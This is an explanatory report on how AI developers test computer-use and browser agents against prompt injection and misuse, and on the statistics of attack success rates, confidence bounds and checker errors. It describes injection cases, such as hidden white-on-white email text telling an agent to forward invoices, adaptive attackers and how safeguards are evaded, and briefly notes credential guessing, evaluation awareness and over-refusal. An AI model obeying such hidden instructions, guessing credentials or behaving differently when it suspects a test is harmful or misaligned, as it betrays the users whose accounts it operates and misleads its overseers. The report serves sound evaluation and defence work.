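# Developer-run safety evaluations of computer-use and browser-use agents: test design, independence and external verification

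## What computer-use and browser-use agents are and how their safety is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard or command line to carry out a user's task. A browser-use agent works inside a web browser, where it reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites. People use these agents to order groceries, book tables, sort email and update records in office software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both offer them, and Google has built one into its Chrome browser. Because an agent can send the wrong email or pay the wrong person, the companies test their agents' behaviour before release. Most published figures on agent safety come from these tests.

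### The agent loop

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot press keys itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, feeds it pages or screenshots, gives it tools and carries out the actions it selects. In *Computer use*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

The harness sends the model the user's task, usually with a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns an action or a short batch of actions, such as clicking at a certain point, typing some text or scrolling down. The harness performs them and sends back a new screenshot, and the model responds again. The cycle ends when the model returns a plain answer instead of an action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation calls this repetition without user input the "agent loop".

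OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind the company's first browser agent, divides each round into perception, reasoning and action. The model reasons from earlier screenshots as well as the current one, so a sentence it read several pages ago can still affect what it clicks now.

What the agent perceives depends on the harness. The first computer-use version of Claude worked from screenshots and counted pixels to decide where to move the cursor. It could miss a notification that appeared only briefly between screenshots, as Anthropic explained in *Developing a computer use model*. Other harnesses let the model read a page's text and structure directly, or write short scripts that control the browser. This affects security because a page's text can include words that no person looking at the screen would notice.

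### Untrusted content and the user's logins

The model receives the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page in the same input, so it may mistake text on the page for the user's instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran early tests of this weakness. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, traces it to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. OpenAI tells programmers in its guide that only direct instructions from the user count as permission. This rule is sound, but the model has to use judgment to apply it on each page.

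In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the instructions of the company that deployed it. A chatbot with no tools that follows hidden instructions gives its user a bad answer, but an agent in a logged-in browser can forward mail, move money or delete files, because websites treat its clicks as the user's own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed.

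Browsers increase the risk of prompt injection in two ways, according to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. Attackers can put text in many places, including advertisements and embedded documents, and the agent can take many actions that they could misuse. One remedy is to limit the agent's access. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out whenever the task allowed. That works, but many of the tasks people most want to hand over, such as email, require a login. OpenAI added that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

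### An invented example

Suppose the owner of a small building firm, who is logged in to the firm's webmail, asks a browser agent to summarise the morning's unread email. One message looks like an enquiry from a supplier. Below the signature, it contains instructions for AI systems to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, written in white text on a white background.

The agent opens the messages in order and reads the hidden paragraph in the seventh. If it treats the paragraph as part of its task, it finds the invoices, forwards them, then returns to the inbox and finishes the summary, which looks normal to the owner.

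A tester would break this story into four elements, which together make up one scenario. The *user task* is the summary. The *environment* is the webmail account, with its messages, its invoices and a working send button. The *place where the attacker can write* is the body of one incoming email; the attacker has no password and can't change anything else. The *harmful goal* is to get the invoices sent to the outside address. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the building firm. As Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

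The agent might instead ignore the paragraph, warn the owner about it, or ask for confirmation before sending anything. It might also try to obey but fail to find the invoices. CAISI counts an agent as hijacked only if it completes the attacker's task, so an agent that tries and fails is scored the same as one that recognized the attack. A low hijacking rate can therefore reflect either good judgment or incompetence, and incompetence was a real possibility with the early agents.

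### Three different safety questions

The inbox case tests whether an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions. The same agent could also do harm without an attacker. Its owner might ask it to collect strangers' personal details from the web, or it might send the summary to a customer by mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for its first browser agent, sorted the risks along these lines, according to whether the website, the user or the model was "misaligned".

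Developers test how an agent handles harmful user requests by giving it tasks it ought to refuse and measuring how often it refuses them. Anthropic gives Claude graphical and command-line tools in a sealed-off environment and sets it 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Because an agent that refused everything would score perfectly, developers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks on an internal set, but also that it refused harmless requests substantially more often than the ordinary chat model did.

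Tests of unprompted harm give the agent ordinary tasks. OpenAI ran Operator, without its protections, on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes later tests that deliberately make mistakes more likely. In simulated workplaces, the agent meets ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, though every task can be completed safely. Training can also cause this sort of behaviour. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training environments had inadvertently rewarded Claude for guessing credentials, and it removed them from future training runs.

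These questions overlap a little. OpenAI's announcement of the model behind Operator listed prompt injection under model mistakes, while the system card published the same day put it in a separate category. The separate category makes more sense for measurement. If the sample of tasks is fair, the rate of accidental errors can be interpreted much like a car accident rate. But an attacker who writes prompt injections looks for a weakness and exploits it repeatedly, so the measured rate depends on how hard the attacker tries.

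Most of the published numbers concern hidden instructions (prompt injection), and so does most of what follows. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, has four tables and a chart on prompt injection, covering coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, but only one short table on malicious computer use.

### The parts of a test

For example, Anthropic's browser test in that card has 110 *scenarios*, each with an attack that the agent encounters in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack. The result therefore describes what happens after an agent encounters an attack, but does not measure how often a user's agent would encounter one.

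The test scenarios need a purpose-built environment, because the live web changes from day to day and a mistaken purchase there would be real. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web of thousands of simulated sites on which Google tests Chrome's agent. The agent requests a site's real address, and a local program intercepts the request and serves an imitation of the site. Every run starts from the same clean state. Google uses real addresses because an obviously artificial one led the model to infer that it was probably being tested, which might have changed its behavior. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness.

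Anthropic's test runs the model in the *harness* from Claude Cowork, a product that customers use. The same model in a different harness would receive different tools and instructions. Small settings matter too. In two related tests, one on coding and one on computer use, runs labelled as having extended reasoning switched off had used it because a default had changed. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks and safety tests, found the error in its own work, and Anthropic published corrected figures.

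*Safeguards* are protections outside the model. Some scan incoming content for hidden instructions, and others block risky actions before they are carried out. Anthropic ran its browser test on Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on and again with them off. The share of attacks that succeeded was zero with them on and 2.64% with them off. The lower figure is closer to what a customer with those settings gets. Claude Cowork never runs without some safeguards, so the higher figure describes the model alone. It does so only roughly, because another safeguard passed some requests to an older Claude model, and most of the successful attacks came through those handovers.

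The *attacker* may be a fixed list of attacks or a system that learns. For the browser test, Anthropic developed attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer models. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker could try an injection in a simulator and revise it before settling on a final version. Between attempts, it could study a full record of the agent's actions and of its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

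The last part is the *checker*, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the attack worked. In the building firm's case, a program could look for the invoices in the sent folder. Anthropic's browser test uses a program of this kind, and its staff then reviewed the successful attacks by hand and judged them all to be of low severity. The choice of checker can greatly change how serious the results look. On 31 injection scenarios, OpenAI's automatic check put Operator's susceptibility at 23%, but after a manual review the company regarded only one remaining case as truly concerning. The two results are compatible because the program counted every instruction the agent followed, while the reviewers judged how much each one mattered.

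These parts together produce the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the checker judges to have succeeded.

### Who runs the test

In a *developer-run evaluation*, the company that built the agent designs the test, runs it and reports the result. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. Developers have good reasons to do this. OpenAI counts its access to its models' internals, knowledge of its own defences and computing power as advantages over outside attackers.

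An outside body runs a *commissioned evaluation* under an agreement with the developer, which may pay for it, set its terms or control publication. For Operator, OpenAI engaged outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) in twenty countries. It advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm and acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases. Gray Swan's injection benchmark, as it appears in the developers' reports, is also a commissioned evaluation. Gray Swan created the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers, and it conducts the testing itself, but Anthropic requires outside testers to leave some of its safeguards switched on.

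In an *independent evaluation*, the developer does not control the design, conduct or publication. CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes close to this. Its staff fixed faults in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, and added their own scenarios. They devised new attacks with the UK institute and published the findings and the improved software. In its account, CAISI describes no role for Anthropic in this work.

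Many tests combine parts from the developer with parts from outside organizations. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacking program comes from Gray Swan, while the agent, the safeguards and the published report are Anthropic's. A single label for the whole test would hide this division, so it is more useful to ask who controlled each part.

### From the first products to routine reporting

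Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024), and Fortune (2026) credits the company with pioneering the field. The product was slow and made many errors, completing 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work on which people complete 70 to 75%. Anthropic already named prompt injection and misuse by users as risks. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that month's model card mentioned internal test sets of injection attacks and recommended a dedicated virtual machine and human supervision. It also described prompt injection as the work of a malicious user. By 2026 Anthropic defined it as an attacker hiding instructions in content that the agent processes, which fits agents much better.

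OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025, at first for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. The model behind it reached 38.1% on OSWorld, and its system card gave at least one figure for each of the three safety questions. When OpenAI moved Operator to the newer o3 model that May, it kept the same three risk categories.

The agents then gained more access. Operator had worked in a remote browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a successor that added a command line and connections to services such as Google Drive, and by December the Atlas agent was acting inside the user's own browser. Anthropic made its Chrome extension available to more users when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It reported an attack success rate of about 1% and warned that even this was a meaningful risk.

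Reporting became more consistent over the same period. An earlier Claude card from Anthropic had separate headings for malicious computer use and for injection in coding, computer use and browsing. For Claude Sonnet 5, in 2026, Anthropic kept those headings and added a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a card for a new flagship model, and both cards included internal injection tests and results from Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI had by then retired two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

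## What an attack success rate measures

### Attempts and scenarios

An attack success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The *per-attempt rate* is the share of the 1,000 attempts that succeed. The *per-scenario rate* is the share of the 100 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The per-scenario rate can't be lower than the per-attempt rate, and it can rise but not fall as the tester adds attempts to each scenario.

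Which of two models looks safer can depend on which rate the developer reports. In the computer-use test in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each model in each of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 2 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 looks safer per scenario (1 of 14 against 2 of 14). Anthropic treats the per-attempt difference as noise, which is reasonable with so few successes. Which rate is more useful depends on the threat. A company worried about one malicious email reaching thousands of inboxes needs something like the per-attempt rate, while a company worried about an attacker who keeps trying the same target needs the per-scenario rate at a realistic number of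 tries.

*Success within k attempts* connects the two. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts in a scenario succeeds. A tester who has recorded n attempts in a scenario, c of them successful, can estimate it for any k up to n by asking how often a random selection of k recorded attempts would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. The tester then averages these estimates over scenarios. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this estimator but counts an attack that adapts over several rounds as one trial with its own budget. Shuffling the rounds would mix the attacker's crude first tries with its refined later ones, so the result would not describe any real attacker.

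### What the rate estimates

Researchers and buyers mostly use these rates to compare systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. They give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Concluding that the new treatment is better assumes that the result will hold for future patients and that three-year survival is a good measure of "better". It would be invalid to compare two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that published work on attacks often makes comparisons of that kind.

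In their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which has three ingredients:

- the *success criteria*, which define what the attacker must achieve;
- a *distribution of goals*, meaning the range of harmful aims the test is supposed to cover and how much weight each one gets;
- the *conditions* of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, knowledge and number of tries.

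For the building firm's inbox, success might mean that last month's invoices arrive at the outside address. The distribution would cover the kinds of inbox, task and harmful goal that the tester cares about. The conditions might let the attacker send one email but not see the agent's response. In a real test, a checker replaces the ideal judgment of success, and a finite list of scenarios replaces the distribution.

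Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so they don't help if the tester has measured the wrong thing.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to answer a request that it should refuse. One earlier study had reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an established one, but the new method drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the established method got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak,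 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak against that model. The two studies used different checkers, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but repetition clearly accounts for much of the success credited to sophisticated jailbreaks.

### Applying the argument to agents

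In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, hidden instructions never succeeded in the coding test with extended reasoning on and safeguards off, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In the computer-use test, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. The news site VentureBeat described the difference as the result of moving "that same attack" from a coding environment to a graphical one, and concluded that the surface most resistant to attack is narrow and constrained.

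Both figures count scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts, so the success criteria match in form. The scenarios differ, as they must when comparing coding with computer use. The problem is the test conditions. Both tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but Anthropic obtained a stronger attacker for the computer-use test because the previous Claude model had already reduced the older one's success rate to 0%. Against that older attacker, Opus 4.6 had a computer-use rate of 0% with extended reasoning and 7.14% without it. Most of the gap between coding and computer use therefore appeared only when the attacker changed. By September the order had reversed. A newer coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, while the computer-use attacker succeeded in 1 of 14. Neither pair of results shows whether coding or computer use is safer.

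A comparison within one test is much more reliable. In Anthropic's browser test for the same February card, an adaptive attacker had 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios. It succeeded in 73 scenarios (18.77%) against Opus 4.5 and 8 (2.06%) against Opus 4.6. Both runs used the same scenarios, number of attempts and checker, with extended reasoning on and safeguards off. Opus 4.6 was more robust on this test, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

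The argument has limits when applied to agents. In jailbreaking, the attacker types the request and success is a piece of text. In prompt injection, the rate also depends on whether the agent reaches the poisoned content and can carry out the attack. The framework can accommodate this, but the tester has to specify more, including the harness, the safeguards and where the attacker can write. The idea of a distribution is also awkward in security because real attackers look for weaknesses, so an average over the tester's mix may be a poor guide to the scenario they choose.

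Chouldechova and colleagues also exclude testing that aims only to find examples. One working attack on a released browser proves that a flaw exists, whatever the attack success rate. Their requirement that test conditions match is slightly too strict. Suppose two agents are tested on the same scenarios with the same checker. If a weak attacker succeeds more often against the first agent than a strong attacker does against the second, the first is very probably less robust.

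### How success grows with repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. They add that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests of unequal difficulty. Agent tests normally involve both.

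The Opus 4.6 computer-use result shows how badly the formula can fail. The rate was 17.8% at one attempt. Equal, independent attempts would give about 86% by the tenth attempt and practically 100% by the 200th, but the reported figure within 200 was 78.6%. Anthropic gave no scenario count in that card. However, every 200-attempt figure for the test is a multiple of one fourteenth, and the Fable 5.1 card gives 14 scenarios for the later edition. So 78.6% is almost certainly 11 of 14, and three scenarios withstood 200 attempts each. (The 17.8% is not a multiple of one fourteenth, so it must average over many attempts per scenario.)

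The scenarios must differ in difficulty. An attacker who learns between attempts should break more scenarios than the formula gives, so learning can't explain the shortfall. If three scenarios were immune and the other 11 each had a 22.7% chance of being broken per attempt, the average success rate per attempt would be 17.8% and the 200-attempt rate would be 78.6%, as reported. In reality, a few scenarios probably fall to most attempts and others almost never do. Correlated attempts add to the shortfall, because an attacker who keeps varying one bad idea gets fewer independent chances than attempts.

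The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario's chance of a successful attack, then averages the results. The answer is never higher than the one the formula gives for the average chance. For example, if one scenario is immune and another has a 20% chance per attempt, the average chance is 10%, for which the formula gives 65% within ten attempts. The correct figure is 45%, because attacks on the immune scenario never succeed.

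The spread of difficulty across requests can also change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a chatbot's output, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and over 49 tries even a small chance can produce a success.

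In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a forecasting method, again for jailbreaks. They assume that the chance of a single attempt succeeding varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts N, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts breaks about 60% of the remaining requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. In one of their experiments, an attack that was less successful than another at a single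 attempt was more successful by the fifteenth.

The method would need care with agents because its curve always approaches 100%, on the assumption that every request can eventually succeed. An agent scenario might be immune, for example because the harness offers no tool that could do the damage. Nobody can tell from 200 failures whether the three surviving Opus 4.6 scenarios were immune or just hard.

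A developer has to measure attack success at the number of attempts that matters, because it can't be derived from the single-attempt rate. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 28.0% against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6, but within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against both models. The 78.6% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 14 scenarios. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 of 14 is about 49% to 95%.

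### What zero successes prove

With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the true attack success rate is zero. If attacks of this kind succeeded in 1% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 110 would still contain no successes about a third of the time. If they succeeded in 5%, that would happen in fewer than 1 in 200 samples.

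The exact binomial bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, makes this precise. For a true rate p and n independent scenarios, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 110 this gives 3.3%. A tester who cares only about the upper limit can use 5% in place of 2.5%, which gives 2.7%. The *rule of three* approximates that one-sided bound as 3 divided by the number of scenarios. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

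| Result | Exact upper bound (two-sided 95%) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| 0 of 40 | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| 0 of 110 | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 0 of 129 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 0 of 1,100 | 0.33% | 0.27% |

The second row probably applies to the 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding, since the other percentages in that test are consistent with 40 scenarios. The true rate could still be several percent.

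Some researchers prefer the Wilson interval, another approximation that, according to *The Framing Gap* (2026), behaves well when rates are at 0% or 100%. Its upper limit is nearly the same as the exact bound, and sample size affects the result far more than the choice of formula. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports two older attacks that never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 144 cases, with a Wilson upper limit of 2.60%, compared with an exact bound of 2.5%.

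Anthropic's browser test shows why. With safeguards on, the attacker made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. Those 1,100 attempts don't justify the bound in the last row of the table, which is ten times tighter, because attempts in the same scenario share a web page, a user task and a harmful goal, and they tend to succeed or fail together. In the run without safeguards, all 29 successful attempts came from just 10 scenarios. If those successes had fallen independently across the 1,100 attempts, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one. A standard correction for clustered samples implies that the 1,100 attempts carried as much information as roughly 150 to 400 independent ones, depending on how the 29 were divided among the 10 scenarios. The clustering might differ with safeguards on, and it can't be measured from a run with no successes, so the cautious choice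 is to use 110 as the sample size.

The 144 cases in *Learning to Inject* raise a similar difficulty, because each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and many cases share one or the other. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) handles such overlap by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole attacker goals and whole user contexts, then computing the interval from the spread of the results. This method is sound when some attacks succeed, but when none do, every new sample also contains no successes, so the interval has zero width.

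Even the 3.3% assumes that the 110 scenarios are a random sample from a wider set. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, separate a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because it must allow for chance in which questions the benchmark included. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

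No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the fixed set of 110 scenarios. The 3.3% upper bound refers to a wider population of scenarios. But Anthropic's staff curated the set and developed the attacks against an older model, so the bound covers only more scenarios of the same kind, attacked in the same way with the same number of attempts. No formula could extend it to a new type of website, a harmful goal missing from the set or a stronger attacker.

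Readers can easily mistake zero successes in a test for proof that attacks cannot succeed. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on zero successes in 129 scenarios, but that result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.8%, even for the kind of scenario sampled. In the browser test that Anthropic published in September, attacks on the same model succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with safeguards off and in none with them on.

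A measured success rate of zero also depends on how many times each request was tried. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model once each, and their language-model checker found no successes. They then sent each request 100 times, with the same settings and no jailbreak, and the checker found at least one success for half of them. When the researchers informally read the responses themselves, they put the figure at about 42%.

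### Errors by the checker

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the checker is always right. Suppose it recognizes a share T of real successes and wrongly flags a share F of failures. If the true rate is a, the reported rate will on average be

T × a + F × (1 − a)

When a is close to zero, so is the first term, and the reported rate is mostly F. The table shows a fairly good checker that detects 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes.

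| True rate | Reported rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.45% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 1.45% | 69% |
| 0% | 1.00% | 100% |

If a developer cut its true attack success rate from 0.5% to zero, the reported rate would fall only from 1.45% to 1%. The same checker was adequate when agents failed half the time.

False alarms distort results more when attacks are repeated, because a single one marks the whole scenario as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a checker that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes will mark 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 attempts each, even if no attack works. After 200 attempts, the usual number in Anthropic's Shade tests, the figure would be 87%.

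The checker can also favour one system over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the checker is right 80% of the time on each. But it errs more towards "success" on one system's outputs and more towards "failure" on the other's, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. For a fair comparison, the checker has to make the same kinds of error on both systems, as well as being equally accurate on both.

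*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors when few attacks succeeded. The researchers collected 1,040 responses to jailbreak attempts on two chatbots and ran eight automatic checkers on them. One author also labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The checkers' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One checker, OpenAI's moderation tool, missed 35 of the 48 successes the author had marked and flagged 45 responses the author had not. Its overall rate was 5.6%, close to the author's 4.6%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a checker works. The hand labels came from one person, and some of the disagreements were about what counts as harm.

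Success is much easier to check automatically in agent tests, where a program can look for the invoices in the sent folder, than in tests where it must judge whether a paragraph is harmful. Such programs still make mistakes, and Anthropic mentions in the Opus 4.6 card that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading problems in an external benchmark. Developers can remove false alarms by reading every reported success, as Anthropic's staff did for the browser test. That review can't find successes the checker missed, and when the checker reports none, there is nothing to read. If a checker caught only half of the scenarios in which an attack worked, the upper bound for 0 of 110 would double, from 3.3% to 6.6%. To rule that out, someone would have to read a sample of the runs that the checker marked as failures.

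## What developers test and report about their own agents

### Hidden instructions in the browser

When Anthropic began a pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, 23.6% of the attacks in its own tests succeeded. Jeffrey reported in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that new safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%. In one test, an email posing as a message from the user's employer told Claude to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and the unprotected agent deleted them without asking. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term prompt injection, called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic".

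The extension is now open to every paying customer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the test first developed for the pilot succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the safeguards off. Anthropic retired the test because it can't rank models that all pass it, and now uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

The 110-scenario browser test in the card for Fable 5.1 is of this newer kind and replays a fixed list of attacks. The table compares its results with those of Anthropic's 14-scenario computer-use test, which uses an adaptive attacker optimized on those same 14 scenarios. Each cell gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All these runs used extended reasoning.

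| Model | Browser, safeguards off | Browser, safeguards on | Computer use, safeguards off | Computer use, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |

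Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the Claude model that best resisted hidden instructions in the browser, by a wide margin. It did better than Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, partly because most of Fable 5.1's failures came through handovers to older models. On the desktop, Sonnet 5 did worse than both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, though that ranking is based on 14 scenarios. Which Claude model resists hidden instructions best therefore depends on where the agent works.

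### What the safeguards do

The two tests use different safeguards. In the desktop test, "on" means that Anthropic's *probes* scan incoming content before the model acts on it. If a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary.

In the browser test, "on" means *auto mode*, which adds a classifier as a second layer. The classifier compares each action Claude is about to take, such as opening a new site or typing into a form, with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. In the building firm's inbox, a probe might catch the hidden paragraph when the agent opens the supplier's email. If it didn't, the classifier might still stop the agent from sending the invoices, because the owner had asked only for a summary.

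The zeros in the browser tests therefore reflect two layers combined and don't show how much each contributed. The desktop results suggest that probes alone help some models more than others. They made no measurable difference for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, but so few attempts succeeded without them that the test could hardly have detected a difference. For Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning off, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 4.86% to 1.04%.

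Probes reduce successful attempts much more than they reduce the number of scenarios an attacker can break. In the harder of Anthropic's two coding tests, they cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. An attacker with 200 tries can fail most of the time and still break a scenario. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for attacks sent by mass email, but less so for an attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it privately.

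Safeguards also become less effective as attacks change. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 without safeguards failed 17.6% of the time on the current browser attacks. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, it still failed 16.7% of the time. The probes from that month barely helped against attacks that red-teamers collected later, although the same model with safeguards had failed about 1% of the time on the test used at the time.

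That announcement and the card give different rates for what appears to be the same measurement. For Opus 5 without safeguards, the rate is 3.8% in the announcement and 2.09% in the card. For Fable 5 with both layers, it is 0.3% in the announcement and 0.09% in the card. The announcement counts only attacks that reached the model, and its default was medium effort, while the card's runs used high effort. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a task. Both sets of figures are correct, but comparing the announcement's rates with the card's would suggest an improvement that did not occur.

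### OpenAI's injection tests

For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI reports how often the model resisted attacks rather than how often attacks succeeded. Resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The system card's text doesn't name the model that scored 96.23%, but it is presumably GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor and the card's usual comparison.

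OpenAI averages this rate over queries to the defending model, so it is closer to Anthropic's per-attempt rate than to its per-scenario rate. The text doesn't give the number of scenarios or the number of attempts in each. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate a confidence interval or estimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red evaluations to measure the result, so the scores may partly reflect practice against similar attacks. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data, which is a good way to check whether the model's resistance generalises. OpenAI describes no such split for indirect injection. The improvement is probably real, since Astra also did better than Sol on Gray Swan's outside benchmark, but the 0.21%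 figure may make it look larger than it is.

OpenAI has already retired two older tests, and it may soon retire its test of direct prompt injection because Astra now resists 99.99% of the attacks. Retiring such tests is sensible for the same reason as in Anthropic's case. But each time, the public loses a consistent way to compare results over time, because the replacement test differs in difficulty.

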